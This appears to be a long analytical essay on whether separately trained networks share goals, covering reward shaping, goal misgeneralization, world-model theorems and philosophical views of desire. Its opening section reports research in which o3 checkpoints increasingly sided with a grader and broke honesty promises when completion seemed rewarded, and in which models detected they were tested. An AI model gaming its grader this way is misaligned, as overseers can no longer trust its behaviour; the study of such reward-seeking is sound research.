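The score, or gap, is the log odds of a style when the grader likes it and users don't, minus its log odds when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in preliminary experiments where they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's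 leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved stages, of one OpenAI training run for the model o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while contrasts between parties other than the grader changed little. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

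| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. The early figures should be interpreted cautiously, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty was enough to cause this.

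These checkpoints are stages of one network, so the experiment shows where one run was heading, not whether separate runs reach the same place. Højmark and colleagues point to signs of reward-seeking in models from other developers as evidence that separate runs do. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. That representation therefore has a causal role in one model, but nobody has matched it with anything in o3.

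The same study gives another reason to distrust stated preferences. Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. One model did recognise this, and it sided with the users because it predicted that graders would reward that choice. Forced-choice questions about parrots and property rights have the same weakness. Twenty-three models could give similar answers because they make similar guesses about what an evaluator wants to hear.

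### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a theory of how training selects motives, which predicts that the o3 trend should be common. Its mathematical framework measures which training pressures make a trait more frequent. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

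An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, helps to explain why. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. If the first kind has probability *p*, the expected reward is

*p* × (average reward when seeking reward) + (1 − *p*) × (average reward otherwise)

Training raises *p* whenever the first average is higher than the second. But the second average also rises as the model learns tricks that suit the task. Suppose training allows 1,000 updates. With one task, that task's tricks get up to 1,000 updates, and the second average may catch up with the first. With 100 tasks, each task's tricks get about ten updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000. The rarer that habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail.

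This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as local skill does. The post's author calls several of the model's simplifications strong and unrealistic. A commenter adds that arithmetic also transfers between tasks but is not reward-seeking. Variety in tasks therefore favours whatever is general, which could be a skill that serves any goal.

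Selection would also favour targets other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a group of motives that would all do about equally well in training, and argues that it has no special advantage over the others. Two networks under the same selection pressure could therefore end up with different motives from this group.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that two reward-seekers generally don't want the same thing, because each cares about the reward for its own current actions. Similarly, two applicants for one job both want to get it, but only one can. Two reward-seekers could therefore work against each other even if an interpretability researcher found matching representations of the grader in both, with matching causal roles. The similarity would help predict how either model will behave, but it would be a poor basis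 for predicting that they will cooperate.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Even a complete record of what an agent does may fit many goals. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, and replace the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s′* with

*R′* = *R* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

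Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The best policy under *R* is also best under *R′*, whatever numbers one chooses.

Suppose an environment has four states: Start, Left, Right and End. From Start, the agent can go to Left or Right. Both lead to End, where the episode stops. The agent receives a reward of 8 for leaving Left and 4 for leaving Right. Let γ = 0.5, and let Φ be 6 at Start, 0 at Left, 20 at Right and 0 at End.

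| Move | *R* | γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | *R′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Left | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 | −6 |
| Start to Right | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Left to End | 8 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |
| Right to End | 4 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −16 |

Under *R*, going left is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 and going right is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Under *R′*, going left is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 and going right is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−16) = −4. Going left is better by 2 in both cases, although *R′* rewards the step right and penalizes the step left. Φ at each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Only −Φ(Start) remains, which lowers the value of every route by 6.

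If two networks each train on one of the rewards, with a critic that estimates the reward still to come, one critic should output 4 at Right and the other −16. Both should output 8 at Left. Comparing the critics would suggest that the networks disagree badly about Right, yet they would make the same choices. Their choices would still match if someone blocked or added a path, because the cancellation does not depend on the layout. The networks share a preference in every sense that matters for behaviour, but a search for matching reward representations could miss it.

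Other rewards agree only because of a coincidence in the training environment, as rewards for reaching the cheese and for reaching the top-right corner did for the first maze network. Agents with different goals can then behave alike until conditions change. Shaping, by contrast, makes agents look different inside even though they behave alike.

### A yellow line and a hundred seeds

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measured how often identical training produces such differences. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow things.

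Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the selection of training mazes. Most agents remained competent in the tests and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so they seemed to have converged on colour. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

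The explanation lies in how the network receives a picture. It gets three grids of brightness values, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

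An agent could find the yellow line through either the red grid or the green grid and earn the same reward. An agent that relied on the green grid couldn't see a red line, so it went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines explained just over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of grid.

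This did not show up in the first test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents agreed when the alternative was a red line because the textured backgrounds were unevenly spread over the three grids. A researcher who ran only the first test on 100 networks would have reported a shared goal.

Among 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three grids, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A sample of five or ten networks would probably miss it.

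A defender of convergence could reasonably reply that these mazes are small and simple, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge, and that richer training would have led the agents to the same goal. If the mazes had included lines of every colour and gems as decoys, only an agent that recognised the shape would have earned the full reward. Huh and colleagues make the same argument about representations.

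The reply works for colour but less well for reward-seeking, since an agent that correctly predicts its grader gets a high reward in every training environment, including those added to tell goals apart. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then has nothing to penalise. More variety should rule out some goals, but the intended goal and reward-seeking would both remain, along with any other motive that earns as much reward.

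Runs can diverge widely when the training signal is weaker still. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9. The trained models ranged from one that professed love for the universe to one that described its answers as complete, well-structured drafts deserving full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a self-chosen reward hardly constrains a model. Still, every run started from the same weights, so shared weights and data were not enough to keep the models similar.

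### A theorem about world models, with the goal supplied

Training can fix a world model much more tightly than this. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns a policy that receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and chooses an action. Goals can be long sequences of steps. Suppose that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the policy succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. Then an observer can work out the probability *P* of each transition between states from the policy's choices alone, with an error of at most

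√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and a perfect policy (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the policy succeeds only half as often as the best one, this limit rises to 0.14, but it falls as goals get longer.

The proof relies on giving an agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. For instance, suppose a button lights a lamp 70% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must bet that the lamp will light either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A good agent bets on "more" for every *k* up to 6 and on "at most" from 7 upwards. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.7, without looking inside the agent.

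Two agents that are good enough at the same goals must imply nearly the same transition probabilities, since each set is close to the truth. This mathematical guarantee of convergence holds for any design and training method, but it covers only the values of the probabilities. The agents might store them in unrelated forms, and the proof doesn't require the agents to store a separate table of probabilities at all.

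The theorem gives no such guarantee for goals, because the experimenter supplies them. Both agents would press the button to light the lamp or to avoid lighting it, depending on the request. The theorem does not cover a maze mouse that accepts no instructions, or an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action. A second theorem shows that even perfect performance by such a short-sighted agent reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities.

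The paper compares its result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. The new theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Of the three, only inferring the goal is made ambiguous by reward shaping, because *R* and *R′* remain equally good explanations even when the policy and the world are known perfectly.

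### One agent's encoder and another's controller

If world models converge more readily than goals, it should be possible to combine the part of one agent's network that perceives with the part of another's that decides. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues did this with agents that learned to drive from pictures. They split each agent into an *encoder*, which turns the picture into activations, and a *controller*, which turns the activations into actions.

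An encoder and a controller from different agents do not normally work together, because each pair develops its own code during training. *R3L* (2024) solved this by describing every picture through its similarity to a fixed set of reference pictures, so that all the encoders used a common code. *Mapping Representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) left the agents unchanged and fitted a simple map between two encoders, using matching observations such as the same stretch of road against different backgrounds.

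The agents were trained with different visuals, such as background colours, and on different tasks, such as driving under different speed limits. An encoder trained on one background could be joined to a controller trained on another and drive well without further training, even when no agent had practised that combination of background and task. The encoders' representations therefore have similar enough geometry for a controller to use the output of another agent's encoder.

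The combined agent performs the task that its controller learned. A fast driver's controller still drives fast when attached to a slow driver's encoder, so the preferred speed is a property of the controller. The minus sign in the avoiding agent is also in the controller.

One limit is that all of these drivers need to locate the road, so training favored encoders that kept the same information. An encoder from an agent with a very different aim might have discarded what the new controller needs. For instance, the maze network that always went to the corner may never have learned to track cheese, so a cheese-seeking controller attached to its encoder could fail to find it. The other limit is that a controller contains skill as well as purpose. Attaching it to a new encoder does not separate its ability to take a bend at a given speed from its preference for that speed.

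A finer version of the experiment could test where in the network the preference arises. Researchers would train one deep network to approach an object and another to avoid it. They would then join the first layer of the approaching network to the remaining layers of the avoiding one, then the first two layers, and so on, fitting a map at each join on half of the mazes and testing on the rest. The combined agent should avoid the object when only the first few layers come from the approaching network, and approach it when nearly all of them do. An abrupt change at one layer would suggest that the preference enters there. If the behaviour changed a little at every join, or became confused in the middle, no single layer would carry the goal. Researchers would also need to check the map, since a flexible one could learn to reverse the object's location and so cause the change in behaviour that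 they were trying to trace to a layer.

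## Whether a goal is a stored feature or a disposition

Researchers could join layers from a network that approaches something to layers from one that avoids it, but this would show where the preference arises only if it arises in a particular place. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question in human minds. Some think wanting something means having an inner representation of it that plays a certain role, while others think it means fitting a pattern of actual and possible behaviour. If the first view is true of networks, researchers could find one network's goal and compare it with another's, but if the second is true, they should compare what the networks would do.

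### A representation and its role

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it is raining". In a passage that the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Jerry Fodor defined having such an attitude as "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) gives the full definition. A person has an attitude to a proposition if and only if

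1. the person's mind contains a representation that means that proposition, and
2. the person stands in a particular relation to the representation, with a different relation for each kind of attitude.

Suppose Ann believes that it is raining and Bob wants it to rain. Both have a representation that means "it is raining". Ann's perception produces hers, and she draws conclusions from it. Bob uses his to choose actions that would make it true, if he knows of any. Philosophers often say that the same sentence is in Ann's "belief box" and Bob's "desire box". In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum stress that the boxes stand for roles rather than places. The metaphor is meant to show that one representation can serve several attitudes, which explains why anyone who can believe something can also hope for it or want it.

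On Fodor's view, a goal is a representation together with the way the system uses it, so a researcher who finds the representation has found only part of the goal.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the concepts active in an AI system are not enough to identify its goals. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the complete proposition, the system might believe it, aim at it or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, as a long-term aim for interpretability. He notes that existing work on attitudes has mostly concerned belief and knowledge rather than goals.

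Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dormant ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations would encode the active attitudes and its weights the dormant ones. Most comparisons between networks use activations, so they could miss a standing preference that exists only in the weights, as the minus sign does in the avoiding agent.

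### A pattern of responses

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), arguing that to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match closely enough what people regard as typical of it. Someone who values their marriage will put time into resolving tensions, accept some setbacks in their career and be alarmed if their spouse seems to grow distant. Wanting a plum rather than a peach is a narrower pattern, and most of it concerns what the person would do in situations that never arise. The dispositions hold only other things being equal, so people still value their marriage while they are asleep or in a bad mood.

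Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. Extraverts enjoy parties, talk a lot and like meeting new people. Something in their brains explains these tendencies, but being extraverted means having the tendencies. We don't expect to find the sentence "I am outgoing" stored in an extravert's brain.

He also imagines two cases that separate the pattern from the mechanism. In the first, a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box. Yet Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. In the second, aliens arrive and gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleased when they succeed, and plan how to get more. Nobody knows anything about their biology, but it seems natural to say that they value molybdenum more than gold.

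In a later article, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel discusses a similar pair of cases. He concludes that a creature with the right pattern of dispositions has the belief even if its architecture is utterly different from ours, and that one with a humanlike architecture but none of the dispositions lacks it. His own account is hard to apply to AI because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so he suggests the term "belief\*" for the part that does not depend on consciousness. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and relies on it in answers to other questions. One could define a goal\* in the same way, as a pattern in the outcomes that a system brings about or would bring about.

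### The chess program and its queen

Dennett raised a well-known objection to Fodor in his review of *The Language of Thought*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The designer of a chess program had said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from its other computations.

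Suppose a chess program chooses the move that lets its pieces reach the most squares. It will tend to bring its queen out early, because a queen can reach more squares than any other piece, even though nothing in the code specifies when to move the queen.

Fodor pointed out that calling the program's supposed belief about its queen dormant doesn't answer the objection, since the program acts on it in every game. His answer relies instead on the difference between a program's rules and its data. No computer can represent every rule it follows, because some rules have to be built in for it to follow any at all, but the data that the rules operate on must be explicit. Fodor therefore requires an explicit representation only when an attitude is an actual step in the system's reasoning. The tendency to bring out the queen is a by-product of the rules, not a step in the reasoning.

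This reply protects Fodor's theory but does little to help anyone looking for goals in networks. If a system can pursue something because of its built-in rules, a search through its data may find no trace of what it pursues. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is a real example. Its preference for short routes comes from the way paths grow, and the researchers found no encoding of length that produces it. Fodor could say that the agent has no attitude towards short routes, but anyone who wants to predict what it will do still needs to know that it behaves as if it preferred them.

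### What is stored and what is accessed

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that Schwitzgebel's account describes behaviour without explaining it. They discuss belief, but assume that a good theory of belief will also fit the other attitudes. One of their examples, taken from Schwitzgebel, is a person who reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, drives towards the bridge anyway and remembers the email only on the way. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of believing that the bridge is closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the person has stored the belief, but the process that chose the route did not access it.

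They also argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west and that the two were parallel. If different situations call up different fragments, a person with contradictory beliefs will act on one belief at one time and on its opposite at another.

Response times offer a way to test the distinction between storage and inference. Someone who has stored "there are eight planets" can agree at once that there are eight, but has to work out that there are fewer than 127, so the second answer should take longer. Because the person is disposed to agree with both statements, the answers alone would not show this difference in mechanism.

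Schwitzgebel replies that he does not object to studying the mechanism, but that the results will describe humans or mammals rather than belief in general. Similarly, an alien could be an extravert even if it lacked the brain circuits behind human extraversion. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he adds that representationalists struggle to specify which of many overlapping representations causes a particular action. The maze network raises the same difficulty, because no single channel accounts for the mouse's attraction to cheese.

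Schwitzgebel's definition lets us compare systems that have nothing in common inside. But the distinction between storage and access helps explain cases like the correct chess sacrifices that Leela's middle layers find and its last layers override. A record of the network's moves would show only that it avoids these sacrifices, not that a small change near the end of the network would let it play them.

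### The sceptical argument

The dispositional view suggests an argument against using interpretability to show that networks have the same goals:

1. Findings of universality compare features.
2. Goals are dispositions.
3. One disposition can rest on many different mechanisms.
4. Therefore, findings of universality cannot establish that networks share goals.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The third premise implies that two networks might share a goal without sharing features, so failing to find matching features would not show that their goals differ. But the conclusion is about networks whose features do match. The sceptic can easily repair the argument by adding that networks with the same features can have different dispositions, as the approaching and avoiding agents show. Even then, the argument shows only that matching features do not prove a shared goal. They could still be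 evidence for one if networks with matching features usually behave alike.

The first premise is true of most of the research, but not all of it. Similarity scores and probes compare what networks represent, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues compared what five Sokoban agents do with their representations. They examined the agents' weights and found that the same kinds of kernel extend paths in each. Researchers could get closer to the agents' goals by also comparing the weights that determine where the paths begin.

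Fodor would reject the second premise, but this would not help a defender of universality much. He too holds that a system's goals depend on how it uses its representations, not only on which ones it has, and a similarity score does not measure that use. The sceptic can therefore replace the second premise with this weaker claim, which both sides accept, and the argument against relying on features alone works whichever view of goals is right.

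The third premise is true in principle, but how often different mechanisms produce the same disposition depends on how broad the disposition is. The approaching agent calculates distances, but another agent could look up each move in a table. A 5 by 5 grid has 25 × 24 = 600 ways to place the agent and the mark on different squares, so a table with 600 entries can reproduce the approaching agent's behaviour exactly. A 6 by 6 grid has 36 × 35 = 1,260 ways, and the table has no entry for 660 of them. The approaching agent can still find the mark on the larger grid if it can encode the new squares. The two agents therefore have the same disposition only on the smaller grid.

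Agents with different mechanisms will often behave differently somewhere. For example, the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line behaved differently from one another once the line was red or green. The more situations two networks agree in, the fewer mechanisms could explain the agreement, so networks trained on varied tasks may converge on similar mechanisms for pursuing goals as well as on similar concepts. The five Sokoban agents are some evidence of this for planning, but they share a design. Even varied testing can't distinguish all goals, because rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same choices in every situation.

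Even if a goal is a disposition, researchers could show that two networks share it by tracing the whole process from representation to action in both. The sceptic is right about most comparisons so far, because they cover only the first part of that process.

### Measuring a goal by how well it predicts

If goals are dispositions, researchers could also try to measure them from behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. They measure how goal-directed a system is towards a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome, by how much better than chance the function predicts the system's choices.

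The difficulty is that a utility function alone does not predict how often an imperfect agent will choose the best action. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that an agent could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single choice, this behaviour has the form

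π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ<sub>*a′*</sub> exp(β*U*(*a′*, *s*))

where *U*(*a*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. The score uses whichever β gives the best predictions:

score = max<sub>β</sub> average of [ log π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log(1 / number of actions) ]

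In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and each is equally likely. Utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is log 2, because exp(log 2) = 2 and exp(−log 2) = 0.5, which gives a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

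0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess would give log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

| Mouse | How often it goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The last row follows from letting β be negative. An agent that reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it, and MacDermott and colleagues reason that neither result is likely to be an accident. But these scores alone don't distinguish the approaching agent from the avoiding one. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative when an agent does worse than random choice. The avoiding mouse would then score −0.69.

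The method can compare networks of any architecture because it needs only a record of their choices. Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any number except zero leaves the score unchanged. In the earlier example of reward shaping, the two rewards differed by 6 on every route, so they would give a network the same score. The score is zero when a system cannot affect the outcome, so an observer won't attribute a goal to a bystander. When the utility function is unknown, an observer can search a class of functions for the one that best predicts the system's choices.

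The result still depends on which situations were recorded. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" get the same score. Scores from different environments are also hard to compare, because the highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options.

### Which cheese, and when?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavioural nor internal methods measure goals objectively. They begin with variations on the mouse example. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese cannot be distinguished from one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. In a third case, a black hole replaces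 the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse can affect the outcome then depends on how the observer describes the situation.

These cases show that some environments are useless for testing a particular goal, but an experimenter can choose others. A mouse that wanders in an empty grid can be put in one with cheese. (The stone is harder to test, but few people will worry about what it wants.)

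The problem of granularity is more serious. If a mouse goes to the cheese every time, we still don't know whether it wants this piece of cheese, any piece, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. Nor do we know whether it would go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow, or whether cream cheese or legal ownership of some cheese would satisfy it. Rajcic and Søgaard state the problem generally. If one goal is described by *n* conditions and a second goal adds one more, some situation may separate the two, but there is always another condition to add, and no finite set of observations rules out all of them.

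In their view, looking inside a system does not obviously help. Two systems might seek cheese by completely different means, so a probe trained on one could fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the environment. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow, and if only cheese is yellow in its world, its behaviour would not reveal the difference.

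To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify the task from a network's raw weights. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. They conclude that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable at the level of raw weights.

The experiment is weak evidence that goals can't be found in networks. Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, so a given weight may play a different role in each. It might work better to use a simpler method and test which examples from both tasks each network classifies correctly. This would usually identify the network's task, unless a single boundary happened to suit both. A classification task is also a limited example of a goal, since the network takes no actions in an environment.

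Granularity is a limit, but it affects perceptual concepts too, as Landau and Keren's case of the dog and the horse showed. Researchers still learn something when they find that two networks respond to the same photographs, and they can be equally specific about goals. Whether two agents both want cheese may have no exact answer, but researchers can choose a narrower question and answer it by observing the agents' behaviour, such as whether both go to the cheese when it is yellow, when it is white and when a yellow ball is closer.

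Rajcic and Søgaard still accept some measurement, but they ask researchers to treat a score as a fact about how well a model fits a system, and to state the model's assumptions. One assumption is that the agent acts alone. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the move may be a bluff or a sign of a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best response depends on which it is. Working through such chains of reasoning quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems interact in realistic simulations, without first assuming that each has a goal inside it.

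### Lessons from fragile and live things

Mid-twentieth-century philosophers ran into similar trouble when they tried to define goals by behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes their main theory, on which a system is directed at an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes ("plasticity") and makes up for disturbances on the way ("persistence"). A falcon that adjusts its flight when its prey turns meets both conditions, and so does a heat-seeking missile.

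The theory has trouble with failure. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse ever appears. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse and also that of catching a bird. The obvious remedy is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. Tugby shows that this remedy meets the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen:

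| Problem | Example for a disposition | Example for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fink: the test removes the disposition | A device cuts the power to a live wire as soon as anything touches it | The owner offers the cat salmon as soon as the mouse appears |
| Antidote: something blocks the effect | Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | Shadows disorient a bird of prey, and it misses |
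| Mimicker: something else produces the effect | A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but someone who hates its sound tears it up whenever anyone strikes it | A bird that is trying to kill only ever wounds its prey, as if that were its aim |

Language models raise the third problem in practice. A reward-seeking model may please its users whenever it expects its grader to reward that, and so behave as if it cared about them. The chess solutions that Leela overrides resemble the second problem, except that the layers that displace the winning move are part of the network, while the boron rods are outside the uranium. Whether Leela is disposed to play the sacrifice therefore depends on whether "Leela" means the middle layers or the whole network.

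Lewis tried to repair the definition by referring to a disposition's *causal base*, the property inside the object that produces the effect. On his version, a live wire is one that would carry current if something touched it and it kept its causal base long enough. This deals with finks but not antidotes, because the rods prevent the reaction without changing the uranium. Adding "unless something interferes" would make the definition true of anything. Tugby does not claim that every such definition must fail, but he thinks it worth considering that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, one that explains how the system would behave and is not just the fact that it would behave that way.

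Even if goals are dispositions, observers have good reason to look for their causal bases, because behaviour alone may not show whether an agent lacks a goal or has one that something is interfering with. For example, a cat that ignores a mouse may not want it, or may want it but be distracted by the smell of salmon.

Tugby also mentions that a system's goal could be defined by its inner representation of the goal, but objects that simple goal-directed systems hardly seem to have such representations. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. If even a thermostat has a represented goal, researchers learn little from finding one in a network unless they can also show how the network uses it.

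### Evidence for each view in a given network

Schwitzgebel's definition allows any mechanism that produces the right pattern, so no discovery about a network's mechanism could refute it. But experiments can show whether a stored representation explains why a particular network pursues a particular thing.

A stored goal would be the better explanation if changing one representation gave the network a new target and left its other abilities intact. The network should then reach the new target from many starting points and get around new obstacles. Editing channel 55 comes fairly close, although it may only change where the network detects cheese. A more demanding test would use Fodor's idea that one representation can serve several attitudes. Suppose a network encodes "the key is in the red room" as a fact and "the key is in the blue room" as its aim. An experimenter would copy the first encoding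 over the second. If the network then left the key in the red room, or brought it back there whenever someone moved it, the experimenter would have found something very like a desire box.

A disposition without a stored goal would be the better explanation if the network reliably pursued an outcome but no edit to a single representation could redirect it. Changing the preference might require small changes to many weights, each with a slight effect on its behaviour. The Craftax agent partly fits this description, since transplanting weights gave it new goals and steering vectors did not. But failing to find a stored goal never proves that there isn't one, because the researchers may have used the wrong labels, as happened with Othello.

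A single network may store some goals as features and have others only as dispositions. The Sokoban agent, for example, stores its planned routes but apparently not its preference for short ones.

One maze network might have an editable target while another relies on hundreds of local reflexes, even if both go to the cheese in every maze anyone has tried. By Schwitzgebel's standard they share a goal, as far as the tests show, while by Fodor's only the first may have one. The difference would matter if someone tried Wentworth's proposal to replace the target of a network's search. Only the first network has a target to replace, so the mouse in the second would keep going to the cheese.
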